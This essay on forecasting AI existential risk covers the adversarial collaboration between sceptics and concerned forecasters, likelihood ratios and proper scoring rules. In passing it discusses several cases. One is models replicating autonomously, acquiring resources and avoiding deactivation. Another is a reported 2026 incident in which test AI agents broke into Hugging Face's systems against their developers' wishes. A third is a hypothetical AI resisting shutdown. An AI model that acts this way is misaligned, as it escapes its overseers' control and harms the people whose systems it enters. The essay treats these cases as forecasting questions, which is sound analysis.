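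The rule also only applies to one person's beliefs. An observer can predict without contradiction that the public will grow more worried about AI, because many people haven't yet thought about it.

If an event would raise someone's estimate of the risk, its absence has to lower that estimate, which is uncomfortable for people who are already worried. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort, a position nobody can hold consistently.

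### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up after running a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction and barely influenced each other.

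The project recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, who were expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The search for these participants began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

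The groups worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million.

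| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' arguments seem to have had little to do with the fall from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI just after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction.

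Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either. In a survey after the project, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that the groups had engaged with each other, though some participants still felt misunderstood.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields often end inconclusively too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars questioned described some change in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could often run an experiment together and look at the result, while participants in the AI study had to ask what they would believe after events that hadn't happened yet.

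### How much one answer is worth

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants considered for about ten minutes each, and four that they considered for about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

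They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much someone expects the answer to change their belief. They used a logarithmic version, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The examples they published fit the formula

$$\text{VOI}=H(p)-\big[c\,H(p_1)+(1-c)\,H(p_0)\big]$$

$$H(x)=-x\log_{10}x-(1-x)\log_{10}(1-x)$$

where $p$ is the present probability of catastrophe, $c$ is the chance of a yes, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and a no. $H$ measures uncertainty. It is zero at 0% and 100%, and highest at 50%. So value of information is the amount of uncertainty that someone expects the answer to remove. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it, so dividing by $H(p)$ gives the value of a question as a share of the maximum.

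Rosenberg and colleagues give one example for each group. The likelihood ratios in the table compare a future with an AI catastrophe to a future without one.

| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present probability of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux resolves yes | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe if yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability of catastrophe if no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
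| Weighted average of the two | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a yes | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of a no | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| Share of maximum value of information | 5% | 9% |

For the concerned person, the average is $0.2\times 6.2\%+0.8\times 29.7\%=25.0\%$, which matches their current probability. To find the likelihood ratios, convert the probabilities to odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 0.333, and 6.2% is odds of 0.066. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.20, so a yes is about a fifth as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. After a no, the odds are 0.422, which gives a ratio of 1.27. A yes therefore lowers this person's estimate of the risk substantially and a no raises it slightly, perhaps because the question is whether someone will solve an important safety problem. For the sceptic's crux, a yes instead more than triples the risk.

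These examples are about as informative as the best question for the median member of each group. The groups are so far apart that a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move from 0.12% to 20%. If each event had a likelihood ratio of 3.5, that would take more than four independent events, all favouring the higher estimate.

For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, would say their own estimates had halved. After a yes, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would put the chance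 of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more.

One possible crux is whether people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030. If they have, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too, so relying on this crux isn't necessarily deference. But it doesn't indicate what that evidence might be, so it is of little use to anyone looking for things to measure.

Several popular topics mattered less than one might expect. The median person in each group wouldn't change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% or more from 2023 to 2030, or if the US government required testing of AI systems before deployment.

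### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

A question can be informative for two people and still leave them as far apart as before. So Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated value of discrimination, which is how much they expect an answer to reduce the disagreement between two people. They measure disagreement by how much each person would gain, in log score (a scoring rule explained in the next section), by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. For probabilities $p$ and $q$, these gains add up to

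$$D(p,q)=(p-q)\log\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

A crux's value of discrimination is how much people disagree now minus how much they are expected to disagree after learning the answer. It is negative when the answer is expected to increase disagreement.

The best shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". A version of this question was the strongest crux in 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

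In the median pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake gave a 15% chance of a yes, and a yes would raise his estimate only to 0.22%. Yael gave a 31.5% chance of a yes. Her estimate would rise to 30.5% after a yes and fall to 19.4% after a no. The gap between them would therefore widen from 22.7 percentage points to about 30 after a yes, or narrow to about 19 after a no.

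Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two people's chances of a yes into a single figure, 22.17%, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% smaller than today's. Directly weighting the two possible gaps gives 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.6%. The 5.35% is the reduction in $D$, which they appear to have applied to the gap in points. By either calculation, the best shared crux is expected to narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by about one point.

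Even that reduction depends on whose probabilities are used. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, so she shouldn't expect the answer to bring them closer. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. By the averaging rule, if two people agree on how likely a crux is, neither can expect the gap in percentage points to change, as long as the more worried person stays more worried whatever the answer.

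An invented example in the same report shows an almost perfect crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and lower it to below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They agree on how the growth would change the risk, so almost all of their disagreement would disappear in 2030.

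The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The two groups gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to a set of severe outcomes within the next thousand years that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. Events before 2030 can't do much to settle a disagreement about how long powerful AI would take to lead to a catastrophe.

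There may be better cruxes than the ones the participants found. Several events together might also change people's beliefs more than any single one, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for estimates that assumed more than one event.

### Stating the probabilities beforehand

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in is relevant to the shared crux but doesn't resolve it, because an evaluator would still have to conclude that leading models could replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild.

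People on either side can fit the incident into what they already believed. A concerned person can say they predicted that AI agents would act against their developers' wishes, and a sceptic can say they predicted that people would notice, nobody would die and the company would tighten its controls. To know how much the incident should change anyone's belief, we need the probabilities each side would have given beforehand. Suppose two people had written down these invented figures for the year.

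| Outcome | Concerned model | Sceptical model | Likelihood ratio | Belief in concerned model, from 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No serious break-in by AI agents | 30% | 70% | 0.43 | 30% |
| A break-in that people contain | 50% | 29% | 1.7 | 63% |
| A break-in that causes grave harm | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |

With these figures, a contained break-in is moderate evidence for the concerned model. If the sceptic hadn't written anything down, he could say afterwards that he would have given it 50%, and the ratio would be 1. The concerned person could just as easily say that she would have given it 90% and the sceptic 10%, and the ratio would be 9. Both may be sincere, because it is hard to remember how unlikely something seemed before it happened.

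The description of the event also affects the ratio. A break-in of any kind has a ratio of 70 to 30, or 2.3. Adding that people contained it lowers the ratio to 1.7, because a break-in is more likely to be contained under the sceptical model. So people should update on the most specific description they have, and ideally list the possible outcomes in advance. The table also shows that a quiet year would have lowered belief in the concerned model to 30%, and anyone who claims the break-in as support should have been willing to accept that.

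It also matters how carefully people choose the numbers they write down. The adversarial collaboration included a question about whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When participants spent about ten minutes on it, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a more careful version, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without the event. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs within two months because of policy responses.

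Another difficulty is that people picture different events when they read the same question, as Alex Lawsen pointed out to Rosenberg and colleagues. If the question is about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may imagine one that defies a government, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory demonstration that only just meets the criteria. They might make the same update after a real event, even though their forecasts suggest they disagree about what it would mean.

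Most of the collaboration's questions don't resolve until 2030. The sceptics' best crux still looks unlikely to resolve yes soon. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey in mid-2026, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.4%. Extinction can't be more likely than that, so this group's estimate of extinction risk was well below 5%, though its members may differ from those in the original tournament.

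### "AI as Normal Technology" and AI 2027

Some questions can show which side forecasts better without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. The next table treats the median forecasts in the adversarial collaboration as if they came from two rival models, and gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the concerned group's model.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
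|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A milestone in AI coding | 65% | 70% | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| US growth averages at least 4% from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| US requires testing before AI deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 |
| Computing needed for a leading AI result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 0.87 |
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.76 |

Unlike the coding question, the testing requirement separates the groups well, but the median person on each side said it wouldn't affect their estimate of catastrophe. The result would show who understood American politics better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a good record on questions up to 2030 should increase trust in someone's estimate for 2100.

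*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, gives a reason to expect the increase to be small. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them, because the two kinds of forecast have too little in common. The essay also contends that hardly any evidence can change beliefs about existential risk from AI, so forecasts mostly reflect people's initial beliefs. The small value of the best shared crux supports this up to a point. But if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, which the sceptics thought unlikely, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, and a tenfold increase is a large response to evidence.

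In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes over most AI research during 2027, and vastly superhuman systems follow within months. The next few years may not settle this disagreement, because many of the obvious measurements fit both views. Rapidly rising benchmark scores fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view because they expect the delay to come between building a capable system and using it widely. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses fits AI 2027 because its fastest progress happens inside one AI company, before most of the economy has had time to change.

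The views differ on whether faster coding leads to much faster AI research, and whether that research then speeds itself up. If AI is an ordinary technology, shortages of computing power and the time experiments take should hold research back even when AI writes nearly all the code. A measured fivefold speedup in AI research as a whole would be strong evidence for the AI 2027 view, while the same speedup in coding alone would be much weaker evidence.

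Dates can also separate the two views, though a late arrival is weaker evidence than an early one. Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027, now has a median of about May 2028 for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Suppose someone who holds the ordinary-technology view gives it a 5% chance of arriving by then. If it does, the evidence favours Kokotajlo's view by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.50 to 0.95, and someone who began with even odds should still give his view about 34%. For a delay to count for more, he would also have to give probabilities for arrival by 2030 or 2032. Even if the Automated Coder arrived on time, Narayanan and Kapoor could still expect people to keep control of it, so the two sides would need to state separate probabilities for what happens next.

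## Proper scoring rules and calibration

After two sides write down their probabilities, someone has to grade them. The grading rule affects what forecasters write, because those who know the rule can work out which number will earn the best grade. Under a good rule, that number is the probability they believe.

### Why the obvious rule rewards exaggeration

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened can reward them for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Under this rule, someone who said 80% gets 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't, and higher is better. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, illustrates the problem with a die. The chance of rolling a six is 1/6. A forecaster who reports 1/6 has an expected score of about 0.72, but reporting 5% raises it to 0.80, and reporting 0% raises it to 0.83.

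In general, someone who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$ expects a score of

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)=(1-q)+(2q-1)\,p$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best report is always at one end: 0% for anyone who believes the probability is below 50%, and 100% for anyone who believes it is higher. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and someone who thought it had a 40% chance would both do best to report 0%, so their disagreement would not appear in the data.

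A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than their belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat the score $S$ as a penalty, so lower is better. For yes-or-no questions, their definition requires that for every belief $q$ and every report $p$,

$$E_q[S(q,x)]\le E_q[S(p,x)]$$

where $x$ is the outcome and $E_q$ is the average over outcomes for someone who believes $q$. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p=q$.

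The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is strictly proper. The penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first term is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, which completes the proof.

The same equation shows that a dishonest report raises the expected penalty by the square of the distortion. Someone who believes there is a 15% chance that coding uplift will reach 3x by January 2027, but reports 5% to look decisive, adds only 0.01 to their expected penalty. The incentive to be honest is therefore weak for small distortions, and a prize or a reputation for boldness can easily outweigh it.

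### Log scores and likelihood ratios

The log score is $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 50% to what happened loses 0.69. One who gave it 10% loses 2.30, one who gave it 1% loses 4.61, and one who gave it 0% loses an infinite amount. To see that the rule is proper, differentiate the expected penalty with respect to the report:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)\big]=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

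This is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the penalty is smallest at $p=q$.

The log score is especially useful for comparing models because it is Bayes' rule in another form. Suppose model $A$ gave probabilities $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to what actually happened on $n$ questions, and model $B$ gave $b_1,\dots,b_n$. The difference between their total penalties is

$$L_B-L_A=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}=\ln\frac{a_1a_2\cdots a_n}{b_1b_2\cdots b_n}$$

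The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of $A$ against $B$. In the cyberattack example from the first section, the two models gave the attack probabilities of 10% and 2%, so their log penalties are 2.30 and 3.91. The difference is 1.61, so the attack changed the odds by a factor of $e^{1.61}\approx 5$. The first model also has the better Brier score, but converting the difference in Brier scores into a change of belief requires the original probabilities.

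When the questions are related, the product is the true likelihood ratio only if each probability accounts for the earlier outcomes. Adding up the log scores of forecasts that someone made all at once and never revised treats the questions as independent.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental AI system that had solved the same five problems, just enough for a gold medal, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model was tested in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, like the human contestants.

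Three years earlier, participants in a tournament on existential risk had forecast when AI would win gold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% to the outcome that occurred, and domain experts gave 8.6%. The penalties under both rules are below, along with what they would have been if no AI had won gold by then.

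| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score, given gold | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Log score, given gold | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Brier score, if no gold | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Log score, if no gold | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Both groups scored much worse than someone who had answered 50%, but the experts did less badly. The log scores differ by 1.32, so the likelihood ratio is $e^{1.32}\approx 3.7$ in the experts' favour. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now put about 79% of their weight on the experts' view. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been only 1.07 in favour of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were risking a lot of credibility for a small gain, which is reasonable only if the event's probability really is as low as 2.3%.

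Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will progress, had registered forecasts on nearly the same question. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. For a yes outcome, Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71, and their log scores are 2.53 and 1.83. The likelihood ratio is 2, which Christiano described in advance as one "bit" of credit for Yudkowsky. He calculated that he would have gained about an eighth of a bit if no AI had won, since $\log_2(0.92/0.84)\approx 0.13$.

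Even such a careful bet left room for argument about the numbers. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said that early in the conversation he had given less than 4% for the end of 2025. He raised this to 8% after looking at real problems and medal thresholds, and defined the event as an AI built before the contest. If a grader used the 4%, Yudkowsky would get two bits instead of one. The 8% is fairer because Christiano attached it to a precise event. The market resolved yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result.

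Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt acceleration in AI progress, from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, which are large for a mathematics contest. But he was much less willing to say that others should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Neither of them had thought about the question for long, and Christiano had never worked in the field, so the result is partly a test of guesses made in a few hours. One commenter said they would multiply Yudkowsky's weight by only about 1.05. That seems closer to right for anyone deciding whom to trust about AI risk, because neither man's broader view implied a particular probability for the medal.

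The problems also affected the result. Christiano had worried that one of the four contests would happen to have problems that were easy for machines. Epoch AI found that the 2025 contest had only one hard problem, based on ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated that easy. Both AI systems failed the hard problem, and Christiano had put only 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years. Epoch AI concluded that the medals were little evidence of progress in capabilities, partly because AI systems could already solve problems of that difficulty. But Epoch AI was judging by what people knew in mid-2025. Forecasters in 2022 hadn't expected AI to reach that level so soon, so the easy problems explain only part of their error.

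### Dates and quantities

A forecast of when something will happen contains many yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible deadline. Suppose two forecasters, Nadia and Owen, give the probabilities below that the Automated Coder will arrive by the end of each year, and that it arrives during 2029.

| By the end of | Nadia | Owen | Nadia's Brier score | Owen's Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
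| 2027 | 20% | 5% | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| 2028 | 55% | 15% | 0.303 | 0.023 |
| 2029 | 75% | 30% | 0.063 | 0.490 |
| 2030 | 85% | 50% | 0.023 | 0.250 |
| 2031 | 90% | 65% | 0.010 | 0.123 |
| Total | | | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The total is a yearly version of the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. In the full version, the sum becomes an integral over all deadlines $t$:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int\big(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le t\}\big)^2dt$$

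Here $F(t)$ is the probability of arrival by time $t$, $y$ is the actual date, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le t\}$ is 1 once the event has happened and 0 before. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, this is the Brier score integrated over every threshold, and it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. A forecast that puts some probability on "never" has no finite mean, and its penalty would grow without limit after the event occurred. So for AI milestones, the grader should fix the last deadline in advance, such as the 2031 deadline in the table.

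Nadia's and Owen's results are much closer under the log score. Nadia gave 20% to arrival during 2029 (75% minus 55%) and Owen gave 15%. Their penalties are 1.61 and 1.90, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in Nadia's favour. The log score ignores how they spread the rest of their probability, while the CRPS also rewards Nadia for putting most of hers on nearby years. Someone planning a safety project around the date might well care how close a forecast came. But if Nadia's and Owen's forecasts come from rival models, 1.33 is the correct factor by which to multiply the odds of Nadia's model against Owen's.

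A grader can score forecasts before the event happens. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the grader can score each forecaster on the probability they gave to that outcome. Nadia gave it 45% and Owen 85%, so their log scores are 0.80 and 0.16, and the evidence at that point favours Owen by a factor of 1.9. Suppose it then arrives in 2029. Given that it hadn't come earlier, Nadia's forecast implied a 44% chance of arrival that year ($20/45$) and Owen's implied 18% ($15/85$), a ratio of 2.5 in her favour. Combining the two ratios gives $2.5/1.9\approx 1.33$ again, so scoring in two stages gives the same result as scoring once after the event.

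Scoring only the events that have already happened favours people who expect everything soon. Halfway through a list of dated milestones, those that have happened are mostly the ones that came early, so this scoring makes someone who forecast early dates for the whole list look accurate.

Forecasters often give a quantity as a range, such as an 80% interval, with 10% of the probability below it and 10% above. The interval score for a range from $l$ to $u$ is its width plus a penalty for missing:

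$$(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0)$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $\alpha$ is the probability left outside, here 0.2. Suppose someone forecasts that METR's time horizon will be between 2 and 6 hours, and it turns out to be 8. Their score is $4+10\times 2=24$. A vaguer range of 1 to 12 hours would have scored 11. The multiplier of 10 is what keeps forecasters honest. Raising the upper limit by a minute costs a minute for certain and saves ten if the outcome is above it, so it's worth doing only while the chance of that is more than 10%.

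The interval score and the CRPS both depend on the choice of units. An upper limit of 6 hours is two hours too low if the true figure is 8, and an upper limit of 60 is twenty hours too low if the true figure is 80. The second forecast gets ten times the penalty for the same proportional error. Because time horizons and computing power grow by repeated doubling, taking logarithms before scoring usually makes more sense, so that equal proportional errors get the same penalty. Differences in log score don't depend on the units, because changing units multiplies both forecasters' probability densities by the same factor.

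### Calibration and discrimination

An average Brier score combines two skills. A calibrated forecaster gives 20% to things that happen about 20% of the time. A forecaster with good discrimination gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate them. Sort $N$ forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability, and let group $k$ contain $n_k$ forecasts of $p_k$, of which a fraction $o_k$ come true. If $o$ is the fraction that come true overall, the average Brier score is

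$$o(1-o)+\frac1N\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2-\frac1N\sum_k n_k(o_k-o)^2$$

The first term depends only on the questions. The second is the calibration error, which is zero if every stated probability matches the observed frequency. The third measures discrimination, and it lowers the penalty when events happen much more often in some groups than in others.

Suppose 20 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A second forecaster says 10% on 80 questions, of which 6 come true, and 60% on the other 20, of which 14 come true. Their calibration error is 0.0025 and their discrimination term is 0.0625, so they score $0.16+0.0025-0.0625=0.10$. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful. Calibration alone is therefore weak support for a model of AI risk,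 because someone who knows roughly how often such questions resolve yes can be well calibrated without a model.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies the decomposition to AI forecasting agents, using a benchmark the two researchers built at their own company. They subtract an agent's Brier score from a prediction market's score on the same questions. An agent can beat the market through better calibration or better discrimination, but if the market is already well calibrated, only better discrimination can give the agent an advantage. The same comparison would work for a model of AI progress, with a baseline forecast such as "the trend continues" in place of the market.

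Murphy's method suits weather forecasts better than AI forecasts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that such decompositions generally assume repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain, and don't carry over easily to tournaments with mixed topics, unequal weights and different time spans. If a forecaster is too pessimistic about AI benchmarks and too optimistic about carbon capture, the errors can cancel within a group, so the forecaster looks calibrated despite being wrong about both subjects. A grader who cares about AI should separate the AI questions, though that leaves fewer forecasts in each group.

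### How many forecasts it takes

The tournament that produced the Olympiad forecasts had 38 resolved questions when the Forecasting Research Institute graded it. Imagine that someone had given 10% to the event in each of 38 independent questions. If the 10% is right, the standard error of the observed frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{38}}\approx 0.049$$

or about 5 percentage points. The forecaster should expect about four events to happen, but seven or more would happen 8% of the time. If the true probability were 20%, six or fewer would still happen about a third of the time. So 38 questions can expose a forecaster who is wildly wrong, but they often can't distinguish 10% from 20%, which would be an enormous difference in an estimate of catastrophe.

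Correlation between questions increases the standard error. If every pair of questions has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance rises by a factor of $1+(38-1)\rho$. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error is 10.6 points, and the 38 questions give about as much information as eight independent ones.

In the same tournament, AI systems did better than most participants expected on three benchmarks besides the Olympiad: MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Domain experts had given these results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The likelihood ratios in the experts' favor are therefore 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. Multiplying them by the Olympiad's 3.7 gives about 65, but as with the ten benchmark records in the previous section, the results may share a cause, which could make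 the true combined ratio far smaller. To calculate it, we would need to know how each group would have revised its remaining forecasts after seeing the first result.

A small advantage in skill takes a long time to detect even when questions are independent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 over the market requires about 350 resolved yes-or-no forecasts. By the formula for the expected Brier score, a forecaster who always knew the true probability would have that advantage over a market that was wrong by 14 percentage points on every question. Few people who forecast AI have made forecasts on hundreds of independent questions that have since resolved.

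### Improper rules on forecasting platforms

Most platforms let people change their forecasts daily and then average each person's scores over the life of a question. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the averaging on Good Judgment Open and other sites run by Cultivate Labs was improper, even though each day's score was an ordinary Brier score. The problem arose when a question closed early. For a question scheduled to last a year, the first two weeks made up the entire score if it resolved after two weeks, but only 2/52 of the score if it ran for the full year.

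In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise it doesn't happen and the question runs all year. A forecaster reports $p$ for the first two weeks and zero afterwards, so their expected penalty is

$$0.1(1-p)^2+0.9\times\frac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

The expected penalty is smallest at $p=0.1/(0.1+0.0346)\approx 74\%$. Honestly reporting 10% gives an expected penalty about three times as high. The effect grows as the first period gets shorter. For a two-year question with a 1% chance of the event on the first day, Sempere and Lawsen give a best report of 99.86%. This seems to be an error, because their formula gives about 88%, which is still a large distortion.

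Many questions about AI disasters can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only at the deadline. On a platform with this scoring rule, the crowd's forecast for such a question might be much too high at first. Sempere and Lawsen give an example in which the crowd's probability started suspiciously high, on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. One question is weak evidence, and they don't think forecasters were consciously exploiting the rule.

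The remedy is to weight each day by its share of the question's scheduled life. In the example, this multiplies both possible penalties by 2/52, and the best report is again 10%. Metaculus already did this when Sempere and Lawsen wrote. Its *New scoring system* (2016) had introduced time-averaged scores and a fix for early resolutions. As a side effect, someone who correctly predicts an early event gets a surprisingly small score. So many users asked about this that Metaculus explained it in its FAQ.

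Using a proper scoring rule for each question can still create bad incentives across a tournament. If forecasters choose their own questions and the platform ranks them by average Brier score, someone with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability $q$ lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know $q$ exactly, because their expected penalty on it, $q(1-q)$, is more than 0.09. The organisers may most need help with those questions. If the platform instead adds up scores relative to the crowd, copying the crowd's forecast is better than leaving a question blank.

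Prizes for the top few places also reward exaggeration. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament between 30 ordinary forecasters and one who knew the true distribution behind every answer. That forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting their forecasts on two questions. Distorting forecasts worsens the average score but makes results vary more, which helps because only unusually good results win prizes.

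Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the early-closing problem. It said it had raised the problem during the US government research programme that used the rule, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company also said that its separate platform for professional superforecasters used a proper rule. Good Judgment Open's FAQ still lists the Relative Brier Score, which compares a forecaster with the crowd, as the site's main measure of accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen's proof applies to both relative and ordinary Brier scores, so the continued use of a relative score doesn't show whether the site has changed its averaging.

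In late 2023, Metaculus replaced its old points with two scores based on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance, and the Peer score compares them with everyone else on the same question. Since March 2024, tournament prizes have been proportional to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus calls this "effectively proper" for the top quartile of forecasters if the tournament has enough independent questions. It concedes that people with totals near zero might gain slightly by exaggerating, since they have little to lose. Metaculus also gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament, which matters for any tournament built around AI benchmarks.

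### Choosing between Brier and log

On a single yes-or-no question, the Brier and log scores always rank forecasters the same way, because both improve as the probability given to the actual outcome rises. Across many questions the rankings can differ, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that even unlimited data may not remove the difference. Suppose one kind of AI incident happens in 5% of years, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 12%. The first has the better expected Brier score, because 1% is off by 4 percentage points and 12% is off by 7. The second has the better expected log score, because 12% is off by a factor of 2.4 and 1% is off by a factor of 5.

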